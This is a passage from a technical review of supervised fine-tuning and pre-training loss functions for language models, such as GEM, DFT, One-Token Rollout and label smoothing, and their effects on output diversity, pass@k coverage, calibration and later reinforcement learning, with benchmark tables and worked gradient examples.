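| Pythia-12B, small prompts | 8.4 | 35.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-12B, short stories | 11.4 | 22.5 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B, short stories | 24.9 | 22.3 | 2.9 | 4.6 |

Overlap rose for all six models on both tasks, except in the last combination shown. That model, Qwen-3-8B, had already been post-trained, and before SFT it kept trying to reason step by step instead of continuing the story.

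Quality also rose in every row, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing, which Self-BLEU does not distinguish from good writing. One alternative loss in the same study, λ-PR, reduced Mistral's overlap on small prompts to 2.9, but the quality score fell to 2.0, far below the untuned model's.

A less accurate model can still be more useful if its answers vary more and a user or a checker can pick the best of several attempts. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) compares two fine-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with ten samples per question. One model gave nearly the same solution every time on more than 36% of the questions. The other was less accurate when it always chose the most likely token, but its solutions varied more and its pass@k was higher.

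### More passes and lower coverage

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) kept the loss and the data fixed and varied the number of training passes. They trained Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition problems to give the answer without any working, and tested it on 500 others.

| Passes over the data | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
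|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

With each training pass, the model did better when given a single attempt and worse when given hundreds. This can only happen across two or more problems, because on a single problem pass@k rises whenever the probability of the correct answer does. For example, a model that gives probability 1 to the right answer on one problem and to a wrong answer on another scores 50% regardless of the number of attempts. A model that gives each right answer a probability of 0.1 scores 10% with one attempt but 99.9% with 64.

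The trained model moved towards the first kind. The probability of its greedy answer, built by taking the most likely token at each step, rose during training. By the end, only a small fraction of its highly confident answers were correct.

This decline is consistent with the earlier decomposition of the cross-entropy gradient, in which the loss also rewards success within two tries, three tries and so on. The decomposition applies to the training problems, where raising the probability of the right answer improves pass@k for every $k$. The decline appeared on new problems, for which the model had grown confident in wrong answers. This is a form of overfitting that does not show up in the usual single-attempt score.

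The effect was much weaker when Chen, Raventós and colleagues trained on worked solutions. After one, three and five passes, pass@64 was 51.2%, 61.7% and 60.9%, while the single-attempt score rose from 4.3% to 9.9%. The direct-answer test probably exaggerates the loss of useful ability, because a model that varies its guesses widely can produce the right short answer in thousands of attempts without being able to solve the problem.

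Chen, Raventós and colleagues found that training can lower test performance at 256 attempts even without repetition. Near the end of the first pass through the training data, they calculated how a training step on problems the model had not yet seen would affect this performance. A step on the easiest problems would lower it. The model tends to be confident on these problems, so training on them adds confidence without much new knowledge.

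Their remedy replaces the probability $q$ of the right answer in the loss with the probability of finding it within $N$ attempts:

$$L = -\log\big(1 - (1-q)^N\big).$$

The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a factor that drops close to zero once $q$ is well above $1/N$. With $N = 64$ and $q = 0.10$, the factor is about 0.008, so training nearly stops. On worked solutions, an approximate version reached 64.3% at 64 attempts after five passes, compared with 60.9% for cross-entropy. On a single attempt, it scored 7.8% versus 9.9%. Changing the loss can therefore recover coverage on the same data, but with lower single-attempt accuracy.

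### Losses that spare some alternatives

Li, Chen and colleagues' method, GEM (for game-theoretic entropy maximization), takes more of the downward push from likely competitors and less from unlikely ones. It raises each probability to the power $1/\beta$, rescales the results to add to one, and uses them in place of the model's probabilities in the gradient. With $\beta = 0.7$, the value in their main experiments, the pushes in the four-token example become:

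| Token | Probability | Push, cross-entropy | Push, GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (target) | 0.10 | +0.90 | +0.94 |
| A | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.72 |
| B | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| C | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

GEM also stops at a flatter distribution than the one in the data. For the film reviews, whose frequencies are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the pushes balance at 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. If a context has only one observed continuation, GEM still drives its probability towards 1, but more gently than cross-entropy does. When the target has reached 0.9 and one competitor has the remaining 0.1, the push is 0.04 instead of 0.10. Li, Chen and colleagues also describe a version with $\beta = 0$ that stops as soon as the target is the most likely token.

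They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a general instruction set for three passes. Average entropy was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. On the programming test HumanEval, the two models scored about the same on single attempts (32.6% with GEM and 32.7% with cross-entropy), but within 100 attempts the GEM model solved 82.5% of the problems and the cross-entropy model solved 75.5%.

Klypa and Cherednichenko later proved that GEM is ordinary cross-entropy applied to a sharpened copy of the model's distribution. With enough training, a GEM model would match a cross-entropy model sampled at temperature $1/\beta$, here 1.43, which flattens the distribution. Fine-tuning usually stops well before the two match, so they can differ in practice, but a fair test of GEM should compare it with cross-entropy at several temperatures.

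Variety and coverage are also only loosely connected in their mathematics results. Although GEM had produced more varied text than cross-entropy, it lowered coverage on GSM8K for all three models tested, for example from 81.7% to 76.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model's average single-sample success rose slightly, from 60.1% to 61.5%. On Minerva, a harder set, GEM raised the same model's coverage from 30.9% to 34.9% and left average success at 15.1%.

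#### Encouraging diversity only where there is a choice

Many positions in a solution have only one good continuation. If a problem asks for the area of a rectangle measuring 5 by 3, any probability on a number other than 15 is a possible mistake. A model becomes accurate by suppressing wrong alternatives, so a method that preserves all alternatives also preserves mistakes. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding entropy at every position during SFT lowered average accuracy from 51.3% to 50.4%, but rewarding it only on the top 20% of tokens raised accuracy to 52.3%.

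Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, make a similar selection. They add a penalty of $(\pi(x) - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$ at positions where the two most likely tokens together have a relatively low probability, which in their main setting means the lowest 30% of positions. The penalty is meant to move the target's probability towards 0.5. But combined with cross-entropy, it produces a push on the target's logit of

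$$\big(1-\pi(x)\big)^2\,\big(1 + 2\pi(x)\big),$$

which stays positive until the probability reaches 1. At 0.5 this equals the ordinary push. At 0.9 it is 0.028 instead of 0.10, so the method slows the last stretch towards certainty without stopping it.

Chen, Liu and Meng then continued training with reinforcement learning, which can reward a good solution only if the model samples it. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the overlap between the Llama model's solutions after SFT.

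| Loss in SFT | Llama overlap | Llama after SFT | Llama after RL | Qwen after SFT | Qwen after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.12 | 22.25 | 35.65 | 43.33 | 56.00 |
| DFT | 51.26 | 25.43 | 30.95 | 54.24 | 55.36 |
| GEM | 38.53 | 20.58 | 32.66 | 40.89 | 55.46 |
| SED-SFT | 35.57 | 22.04 | 37.71 | 42.29 | 57.20 |

DFT scored highest after SFT and lowest after reinforcement learning, as one would expect if it had removed alternatives that the later stage needed. However, GEM also ended with a lower score than cross-entropy despite its greater variety, so variety alone does not predict the final score. In pre-training, Wu and colleagues found that lower entropy helped later reinforcement learning.

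SED-SFT's advantage also depends on its settings. On the Llama model, applying the penalty to 50% or 20% of positions gave scores of 35.73 and 35.68, practically the same as cross-entropy, and applying it to 80% gave 34.18. The 37.71 in the table is the best score from six settings.

#### Label smoothing

A model is overconfident when its stated probabilities exceed its rate of success. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that calibration got markedly worse after instruction tuning in various open models. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. The model probably did not memorise wordings in those languages during tuning, so the excess confidence seems to spread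 well beyond the tuning examples.

Label smoothing keeps training from pushing the logits apart indefinitely. In the earlier example with 50,000 tokens, the loss is lowest when the demonstrated token's logit is about 13 above the others, and a wider gap would raise it. Huang, Lu and Zeng found that label smoothing can keep a model calibrated throughout SFT. They also found that it works much less well in some settings, and they link this to the model's hidden size (the length of its internal vectors) and vocabulary size.

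Label smoothing limits confidence but doesn't protect good alternatives, because it gives a sensible alternative such as "tea" the same tiny share of the target as a word that makes no sense. One remedy Xie and colleagues list is to include several valid responses to each prompt in the training data.

### Narrow data and the cross-entropy loss

Cross-entropy loss trains a model to match the frequencies in its data, so with enough demonstrations the model should preserve valid alternatives at the rate people use them. It can't learn those rates from a single demonstration, which shows only one alternative. Suppose 70% of a film's reviewers call it "excellent", 20% "superb" and 10% "dull". If many separate models were each trained to completion on one randomly chosen review, about 70% of them would always write "excellent", 20% "superb" and 10% "dull", so the frequencies would be right only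 when averaged over the models.

For the true frequencies, the chance that two draws agree (the earlier $S$) is 0.54. A model that exactly fits $n$ randomly drawn reviews has an expected value of

$$0.54 + \frac{0.46}{n},$$

or 1 for one review, 0.69 for three and 0.59 for ten. The loss is the same in each case, and the excess repetition comes entirely from the small sample.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) derives a general version for models that do not fit their data exactly. Sampling noise always adds repetition, but a model's starting bias can add to it or offset it. In experiments on synthetic languages, small transformers trained from random initialisation were too diverse at the smallest sample sizes and too repetitive at most others.

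They then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on different numbers of examples, using plain cross-entropy on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a question. They divided the model's chance of giving the same answer twice by the chance that two people in the group agreed, so a ratio of 1 means human-level diversity and a higher ratio means less diversity. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began close to 1, but fine-tuning on small amounts of data raised its ratio, which reached 2.22 on the US General Social Survey. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey had median ratios within 10% of 1.

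The models did not need many answers to each exact prompt. The General Social Survey test covered 18,270 pairs of question and group, and 3,000 examples could include at most a sixth of them. The models must have pooled information across similar questions and groups, just as similar contexts constrain each other's predictions in pre-training. Skobelev, Fithian and Han also stopped the runs early, which limits the damage from repeated passes.

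Diversity is harder to measure in long responses than in survey answers, which are chosen from a short list. Skobelev, Fithian and Han fine-tuned the same models on accepted human solutions to programming problems and compared the structure of the code. Before fine-tuning, the two Gemma models had too little diversity and the two Qwen models had too much, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. After fine-tuning, all four were closer to 1.

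They also prove that the gap between the model's and the target's chance of agreement is at most

$$\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi)}.$$

For a single token with a divergence of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. But divergences add up over a response, so 0.01 at each of 100 tokens gives a total of 1, and the bound then allows any gap. The theorem guarantees the right diversity for a nearly perfect model, but for long texts it gives little idea of how close to perfect the model must be.

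Two other experiments change the demonstrations but keep the ordinary loss. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both responses of each pair. The rejected response became much more likely, while the probability of the preferred one rose about as it had before. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian (2026) has a model write several solutions to each problem, each time showing it the earlier attempts and asking for a different one. Fine-tuning on these solutions increased variety and coverage.

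Klypa and Cherednichenko nevertheless call the loss of diversity "an inherent characteristic of the standard SFT pipeline". They compare the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning, whereas Skobelev, Fithian and Han compare it with the people who supplied the data. Both results can hold, because if the demonstrations are more alike than the original model's outputs, a model that matches them perfectly will be less varied than before.

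These experiments point to narrow data and long training as the main causes, with the loss determining how quickly a model fits the data to an extreme. Instruction sets usually have only one response per prompt, and a loss such as GEM partly substitutes for the missing demonstrations. But it uses the model's existing probabilities to estimate which alternatives are good, while additional demonstrations would supply that information.

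## Training with separate rewards for wrong tokens

Most of the fine-tuning methods described so far change the reward of the demonstrated token and leave the reward of every competing token at zero. But the policy-gradient form allows a reward for every token in the vocabulary, so a designer can also give competing tokens nonzero rewards. The table lists six losses in this form. The last two columns show the results for the four-token example, in which X is the target.

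| Loss | Reward for the target | Reward for a competitor $a$ | X | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $1/\pi(x)$ | 0 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Label smoothing | $(1-\epsilon+\epsilon/V)/\pi(x)$ | $\epsilon/(V\pi(a))$ | 9.25 | 0.04, 0.10, 0.50 |
| Focal loss | $(1-\pi(x))^{\gamma}/\pi(x)$ | 0 | 8.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| DFT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| One-Token Rollout | 1 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 |
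| Generalised objective of Wu and colleagues | $(1/\pi(x))^{(1-\pi(x))^{\beta}}$ | $\tilde\lambda$ inside the top 100, $\hat\lambda$ outside | 10.6 or 8.9 | set by the designer |

For label smoothing, $\epsilon$ is the share of the target spread over all $V$ tokens, here 10%. For focal loss, $\gamma$ is 2, and the row's values are calculated with the factor $(1-\pi(x))^\gamma$ as a fixed weight. Differentiating that factor as well adds a second positive term and raises X's reward to 12.2. The two values in the last row are for $\beta = -0.25$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

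### Penalties for repeated words

Explicit penalties on wrong tokens came before the interpretation of cross-entropy as a reward. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck et al., 2019) used them to stop models from repeating themselves. The method keeps the ordinary loss and adds a term $-\log(1-\pi(c))$ for each token $c$ in a set of negative candidates. According to *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023), the candidates are usually the tokens that have already appeared, except the target, and a constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

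Differentiating the extra term gives each candidate a reward of $-\alpha/(1-\pi(c))$. The penalty is close to $\alpha$ for an unlikely token and grows without limit as the token's probability approaches 1. If A had already appeared in the four-token example and $\alpha$ were 1, A's reward would be −2.5, and the pushes on the logits of X, A, B and C would be +1.05, −1.20, +0.125 and +0.025. B and C still have a reward of zero, but their logits go up because the average reward has dropped from 1 to −0.5, which puts zero above average.

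*Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes a second version, in which the model writes its own continuation and training penalizes each token that belongs to a repeated phrase. A program can detect repetition without being given the correct word. It can't detect most other wrong tokens this way, so later methods had to use cruder rules.

### One-Token Rollout

One-Token Rollout (OTR), a method by Ming and colleagues, penalizes every competing token that the model draws. At each position of a demonstration, OTR divides the logits by a temperature of 1.3 before the softmax, which flattens the distribution, and draws 256 tokens from the result. It gives each draw a reward of 1 if it is the target and −0.1 if it is not. It then averages reward times $\nabla \log \pi$ over the draws, where $\pi$ is the original, unflattened distribution.

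In the four-token example, flattening raises X's probability from 0.10 to 0.132, so about 34 of the 256 draws would be X. If a target's flattened probability were 0.001, all 256 draws would miss it 77% of the time, and in those cases the update would consist only of penalties.

#### Why the temperature matters

At a temperature of 1, the penalty would hardly matter. The probability-weighted gradients of the competitors sum to minus the target's, so the expected update would be

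$$\nabla \pi(x) - 0.1 \sum_{a \neq x} \nabla \pi(a) = 1.1\, \nabla \pi(x),$$

which is the DFT update made 10% longer. The Adam optimizer would largely absorb the difference.

At 1.3, the samples come from a flattened distribution $\pi'$, and OTR does not correct for the mismatch. The expected push on the logit of token $k$ becomes

$$1.1\,\pi'(x)\,\big(\mathbb{1}(k = x) - \pi(k)\big) + 0.1\,\big(\pi(k) - \pi'(k)\big).$$

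The first part points in the same direction as the cross-entropy step. The second part, which does not depend on the target, raises the logits of the tokens the model already favours, which are those that flattening makes less likely, and lowers the rest.

| Token | Probability | Flattened probability | Push at temperature 1 | Push at temperature 1.3 | Share from the second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
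| X (target) | 0.10 | 0.132 | +0.099 | +0.127 | −0.003 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.524 | −0.066 | −0.079 | +0.008 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.267 | −0.028 | −0.038 | −0.002 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.077 | −0.006 | −0.010 | −0.003 |

The penalty therefore sharpens the model's distribution a little at every position, whatever the demonstration contains. A bonus for competitors flattens it instead, which probably explains why training failed when Ming and colleagues gave competitors +0.1. The number of target tokens among the draws rose at first and then collapsed. They suspect that the bonus raised the probability of every drawn token, but at temperature 1 the same bonus would only have shortened the expected step by 10%.

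Flattening could cause the collapse by making training lower the logits of tokens that the model already predicts correctly. For example, if a target has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01 is spread evenly over a thousand tokens, flattening cuts the target's share of the draws to 0.87. With a bonus of 0.1, the push on the target's logit is then −0.004, whereas at temperature 1 it would be +0.009.

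#### Results on five models

Ming and colleagues trained on 5,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and went through the data twice. The table gives averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, two programming benchmarks and three general reasoning tests.

| Model | Mathematics, SFT | Mathematics, OTR | Programming, SFT | Programming, OTR | General, SFT | General, OTR |
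|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.52 | 35.76 | 52.90 | 54.60 | 20.68 | 21.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.61 | 41.23 | 63.30 | 64.10 | 29.31 | 29.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.98 | 45.61 | 65.55 | 68.45 | 30.41 | 31.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.65 | 48.77 | 70.70 | 72.10 | 31.08 | 32.46 |
| Olmo3-7B | 37.12 | 40.00 | 52.60 | 55.65 | 18.71 | 19.59 |

OTR has the higher average in every case. SFT scored higher in 6 of the 60 individual comparisons, including both AIME competitions for Qwen3-8B (15.20 against 14.80 in 2024 and 15.63 against 14.17 in 2025) and Minerva for Olmo3-7B (22.33 against 21.75). Much of the largest gap, on Qwen3-4B, is due to SFT's poor results there. On GSM8K, SFT scored 74.13 and OTR scored 91.98. The model had scored 86.90 before training, although that test included worked examples in the prompt.

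In a second experiment, which used data and settings from the DFT paper, OTR raised the mathematics average from 27.91 to 30.31 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 36.84 to 39.28 for Qwen3-4B. SFT scored higher than OTR on two of the seven benchmarks for Qwen3-4B.

Ming and colleagues attribute the gains to on-policy data. The temperature-1 calculation counts against this explanation, since DFT has almost the same expected update without sampling any tokens. Sampling also adds noise, though it adds little training time. Training Qwen2.5-7B took 2 hours and 7 minutes with OTR and 2 hours and 6 minutes with SFT.

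Ming and colleagues also call the penalty crucial and write that a reward of −0.1 for competing tokens "almost universally outperforms" a reward of zero. In their tables, −0.1 does better in 15 of 24 comparisons, including only 7 of the 14 in mathematics.

| Reward for competitors | Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B, general | Qwen3-4B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 35.06 | 46.48 | 20.87 | 31.69 |
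| −0.1 | 35.76 | 45.61 | 21.10 | 31.57 |
| 0 | 35.31 | 45.58 | 21.31 | 30.57 |
| 0.01 | 34.89 | 44.82 | 21.05 | 28.29 |

For Qwen3-4B in mathematics, OTR without a penalty beats SFT by 8.60 points, and the penalty of −0.1 adds another 0.03. Without the penalty, competing tokens get zero reward and OTR is a noisy form of DFT with slightly different weights, so most of its advantage over SFT seems to come from the same source as DFT's. The penalty helps Qwen3-4B more on general reasoning, where it adds one point.

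Their last piece of evidence is that OTR models end up drawing the target more often than SFT models, from which they infer a lower perplexity on the training data. This doesn't follow, because how often a model draws the target depends on the average probability of the targets, while perplexity depends on their average log probability. A model that gives two targets probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 draws the target more often than one that gives both 0.45, but its perplexity is 10.1, compared with 2.2 for the other model. DFT is designed to maximise the average probability.

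### A generalised reward for pre-training

Wu and colleagues apply separate rewards to pre-training. Their objective has one setting for the target and two for the competitors.

The exponent $\beta$ changes the target's reward from $1/\pi(x)$ to

$$\left(\frac{1}{\pi(x)}\right)^{(1-\pi(x))^{\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 0$, the outer exponent is 1 and the reward is the ordinary one. A negative $\beta$ makes the exponent larger than 1 and raises the reward, and a positive $\beta$ lowers it. Dividing by $1/\pi(x)$ gives the weight relative to cross-entropy:

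| Target's probability | $\beta = -0.25$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.93 |

The weight returns to 1 at both ends of the range and never goes above 1.14 for the negative setting or below 0.81 for the positive one. Wu and colleagues write that negative values produce large updates that "aggressively concentrate probability mass". That description seems too strong for a change of at most 14%. By comparison, DFT gives a target with probability 0.1 a weight of 0.1.

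The two settings also change the end point of training only slightly. In the film example, the frequencies are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Solving for equal average rewards gives probabilities of 0.709, 0.196 and 0.095 with $\beta = -0.25$, and 0.698, 0.198 and 0.104 with $\beta = 0.5$.

A wrong token gets a reward of $\tilde\lambda$ if it is among the model's 100 most likely tokens and $\hat\lambda$ if it is not. Equal values would only rescale the cross-entropy step, so the rewards change its direction only when the two values differ. Of the two settings compared earlier, one gives wrong tokens in the top 100 a reward of 0.1, and the other gives those outside it, the tail, a reward of −0.1.

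Cross-entropy already gives every competitor an advantage of −1, and the tail penalty changes this to about −1.1 for tokens that usually have little probability to lose. If the tail of the four-token example consisted of C alone, the penalty would change the push on C from −0.050 to −0.055 and barely change the other pushes. Over a whole data set, a rare token's probability would settle about 9% below its true frequency. For example, a token that follows a context once in 100,000 times would get a probability of about one in 110,000.

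The top 100 competitors are simply those the model ranks highest, so a sensible word that it ranks 150th gets the penalty and a bad word that it ranks 50th doesn't. Li and colleagues had a better criterion for their image generators, because the distance between two image codes indicates how similar their patches look. There is no equally direct measure of whether one word could replace another in a given sentence.

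#### Scores after pre-training and mid-training

Wu and colleagues trained models of five sizes on 500 billion tokens of mostly general text. Two were dense models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and three were mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token (0.3 billion of 5 billion, 0.5 billion of 10 billion, and 1 billion of 20 billion). They then mid-trained the 4-, 10- and 20-billion-parameter models on another 100 billion tokens with much more reasoning text, using the same rewards. The table shows averages over 19 benchmarks.

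| Model and stage | Cross-entropy | $\beta = -0.25$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | Tail penalty | Top-100 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, pre-training | 31.55 | 31.41 | 31.08 | 31.16 | 31.59 |
| 4B, pre-training | 42.62 | 43.11 | 42.44 | 42.48 | 42.55 |
| 5B, pre-training | 39.12 | 39.69 | 39.01 | 38.59 | 38.66 |
| 10B, pre-training | 44.11 | 44.89 | 44.52 | 44.75 | 44.22 |
| 20B, pre-training | 49.80 | 50.27 | 49.99 | 50.11 | 49.86 |
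| 4B, mid-training | 52.75 | 52.76 | 52.23 | 53.00 | 52.57 |
| 10B, mid-training | 50.85 | 51.13 | 50.60 | 50.92 | 51.06 |
| 20B, mid-training | 59.53 | 60.36 | 59.38 | 59.53 | 60.29 |

Perplexity converged to similar values in every setting. At 1 billion parameters, cross-entropy scored slightly higher than both values of $\beta$. From 4 billion upwards, $\beta = -0.25$ led cross-entropy by 0.5 to 0.8 points after pre-training. Wu and colleagues conclude that settings that favour precision improve more as models grow, but the pre-training lead was no larger at 20 billion parameters (0.47) than at 4 billion (0.49). After mid-training, the lead was 0.01, 0.28 and 0.83 points.

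#### Scores after reinforcement learning

The last stage was 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO on mathematics problems. The pipeline had no SFT stage. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers at a temperature of 1.0. Wu and colleagues then tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, with 128 answers per problem. They report the average accuracy of single answers, the accuracy of the most common answer, and the chance that at least one of 64 answers is correct.

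| Model and measure | Cross-entropy | $\beta = -0.25$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | Tail penalty | Top-100 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, single answer | 20.49 | 21.34 | 21.37 | 21.25 | 21.19 |
| 4B, majority vote | 28.26 | 28.83 | 27.87 | 27.79 | 28.04 |
| 4B, any of 64 | 50.99 | 50.43 | 50.09 | 51.18 | 50.26 |
| 10B, single answer | 14.37 | 16.18 | 14.49 | 16.50 | 14.74 |
| 10B, majority vote | 22.43 | 22.53 | 22.49 | 23.82 | 21.72 |
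| 10B, any of 64 | 47.52 | 50.75 | 49.59 | 49.87 | 49.42 |
| 20B, single answer | 34.79 | 36.06 | 32.41 | 36.02 | 34.13 |
| 20B, majority vote | 43.73 | 43.06 | 42.19 | 45.48 | 41.96 |
| 20B, any of 64 | 65.55 | 67.54 | 68.03 | 67.57 | 64.57 |

Some of the detailed results for the 20-billion model contain copying errors. With $\beta = -0.25$, the row for the AMC 2023 competition repeats the 10-billion model's scores, and the row for AIME 2025 seems to contain the missing AMC scores. The printed rows average 37.5, but the reported average is 36.06. The reported average would be correct if the true AIME score were about 13.9, which is close to the scores in the other settings, so the errors probably affect only the rows.

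### Whether a more peaked model is a better start

Wu and colleagues conclude from these results that a more peaked pre-trained distribution gives reinforcement learning a better space to explore. This goes against the usual expectation that a higher-entropy model tries more things and so finds more solutions.

The best evidence for their view is that the two larger models went from behind cross-entropy to ahead of it during reinforcement learning. On single answers, the 20-billion model with $\beta = -0.25$ was 2.0 points behind after 100 steps and 1.3 points ahead after 1,000. The 10-billion model went from slightly behind to 1.8 points ahead. A head start in accuracy can't explain this, so something about these models seems to have let them improve faster.

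The differences are small, however, and the tables list a single run for each setting, with no error bars. Scores also fluctuate within a run. Between steps 400 and 500, the 4-billion-parameter model with the tail penalty fell from 17.29 to 16.17, a larger change than any final difference at that size. At this size, all four alternatives to cross-entropy finished between 21.19 and 21.37, although two were meant to sharpen the distribution and two to flatten it. Since opposite changes gave nearly the same gain over cross-entropy, the cross-entropy run most likely scored somewhat low by chance.

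The two settings for competitors allow a further check. As calculated earlier, the tail penalty and the top-100 bonus have nearly the same expected update. Yet the tail penalty finished 1.8 points higher on single answers at 10 billion parameters and 1.9 points higher at 20 billion. Either reinforcement learning is very sensitive to tiny changes in pre-training, or runs can differ by almost two points for no systematic reason. In the second case, chance could account for every gain over cross-entropy in the table. (Wu and colleagues themselves describe the tail penalty both as keeping local entropy high and as promoting precision.)

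#### Sampling temperature and majority votes

A fixed sampling temperature may also favour the more peaked models. As in the comparison of SFT with DFT, a flatter model makes more random errors at a temperature of 1.0, so reinforcement learning has fewer successes to reward. A lower temperature for that model might remove the disadvantage, but Wu and colleagues used the same temperature for all models.

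Majority votes give some indication of how much sharpening contributes, because a model's majority score doesn't improve when it gives its most common answer more often. At 10 billion parameters, $\beta = -0.25$ raised single-answer accuracy by 1.8 points and the majority score by only 0.1. At 20 billion, single-answer accuracy rose by 1.3 points while the majority score fell by 0.7. This pattern looks like sharpening, but the chance of at least one correct answer among 64 also rose, by 3.2 points at 10 billion and 2.0 at 20 billion, and sharpening alone would be more likely to lower it.

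#### Entropy collapse with the flatter setting

With $\beta = 0.5$, the models started reinforcement learning with more entropy but lost it early in the run. Their responses became much shorter at the same time and took a while to recover. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that starting with a flatter token distribution does not keep a model exploring, which seems right given how quickly the entropy fell.

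The collapse did not clearly reduce the range of problems the models could solve. At 20 billion parameters, the $\beta = 0.5$ model had the lowest single-answer accuracy of the five models but the highest score when one correct answer out of 64 was enough.

The reinforcement learning software may also have contributed. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Qwen3-8B model whose entropy collapsed under DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but rose rapidly after fixes to numerical precision. Wu and colleagues used two of DAPO's techniques, so a flat starting distribution may collapse under one implementation but not under another.

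#### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

No other group seems to have repeated the pre-training experiment, but several have varied the stage just before reinforcement learning. *PriFT* (2026) compares fine-tuning losses as starting points. Models trained with DFT were better than SFT models before reinforcement learning but gained less from it, especially in the chance of a correct answer within 16 attempts. The paper's own method, which keeps a broader range of token entropies than DFT, had the best overall results after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B-Base, one version beat the strongest baseline by 4.98 points on single answers. An earlier comparison by Chen, Liu and Meng also found that DFT's lead disappeared after reinforcement learning, so strong sharpening just before reinforcement learning does seem to reduce the gains from it. Wu and colleagues made much milder changes than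 DFT does.

*ASTER* (2026) reports the opposite pattern to theirs for models that use tools while reasoning. It compared several sets of demonstrations for the initial fine-tuning, and the set that led to the highest entropy throughout reinforcement learning also led to the best final performance. But different demonstrations also teach different behaviour, so the higher entropy may not have caused the better performance.

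*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares fine-tuning on an agent's actions alone with fine-tuning on both the actions and the environment's responses. At 4 billion parameters, both models began reinforcement learning with similar entropy and reward. The model trained on both then kept more entropy and ended with a higher reward, so the starting entropy evidently did not determine the result. At 8 billion parameters, the model trained on both again kept more entropy, but the rewards converged, so the entropy kept during training did not determine the reward.

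*Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that raising the probability of an expert's response must lower the total probability of all other responses, which reduces entropy and confines later exploration to responses similar to the expert's. But entropy need not fall at first if the expert's response was unlikely, as with the step in favour of X in the four-token example.

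Research on exploration gives Wu and colleagues some support. According to *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026), token entropy alone can't show whether a model explores usefully. One method tested there raises the sampling temperature whenever entropy drops too far, and this consistently produced attempts from which the software couldn't extract an answer.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on whether SFT comes first. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished pre-training checkpoints, which raised both single-answer accuracy and the chance of success within 32 attempts. With SFT in between, single-answer accuracy still improved, but the range of problems the model could solve did not widen. Wu and colleagues' results come from a pipeline without SFT, so they may not carry over to the more usual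 pipeline that includes it.

*ExpRL* (2026) suggests that a model can gain accuracy without losing entropy. It uses a form of reinforcement learning for mid-training and reports better accuracy on both single and repeated attempts before the final stage. Token entropy stayed fairly stable or rose slightly. With ordinary GRPO, entropy fell fastest and the fewest new problems became solvable.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, changed the pre-training reward much more than Wu and colleagues did. Their model writes a short chain of thought before predicting a token, and the reward goes to the thought:

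$$r = \log p(x \mid \text{context, thought}) - \log \bar p(x \mid \text{context}),$$

where $\bar p$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without thinking. A thought that raised X's probability from 0.10 to 0.20 would earn 0.69. The competing next tokens get no reward of their own.

After this training on a billion tokens, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 36.03 on mathematics and science, compared with 30.85 after ordinary training on the same tokens. After both models went through the same SFT and reinforcement learning, they averaged 42.51 and 39.90. The lead shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the gains compound. The 2.6-point lead is still larger than any single-answer gain over cross-entropy that Wu and colleagues report.

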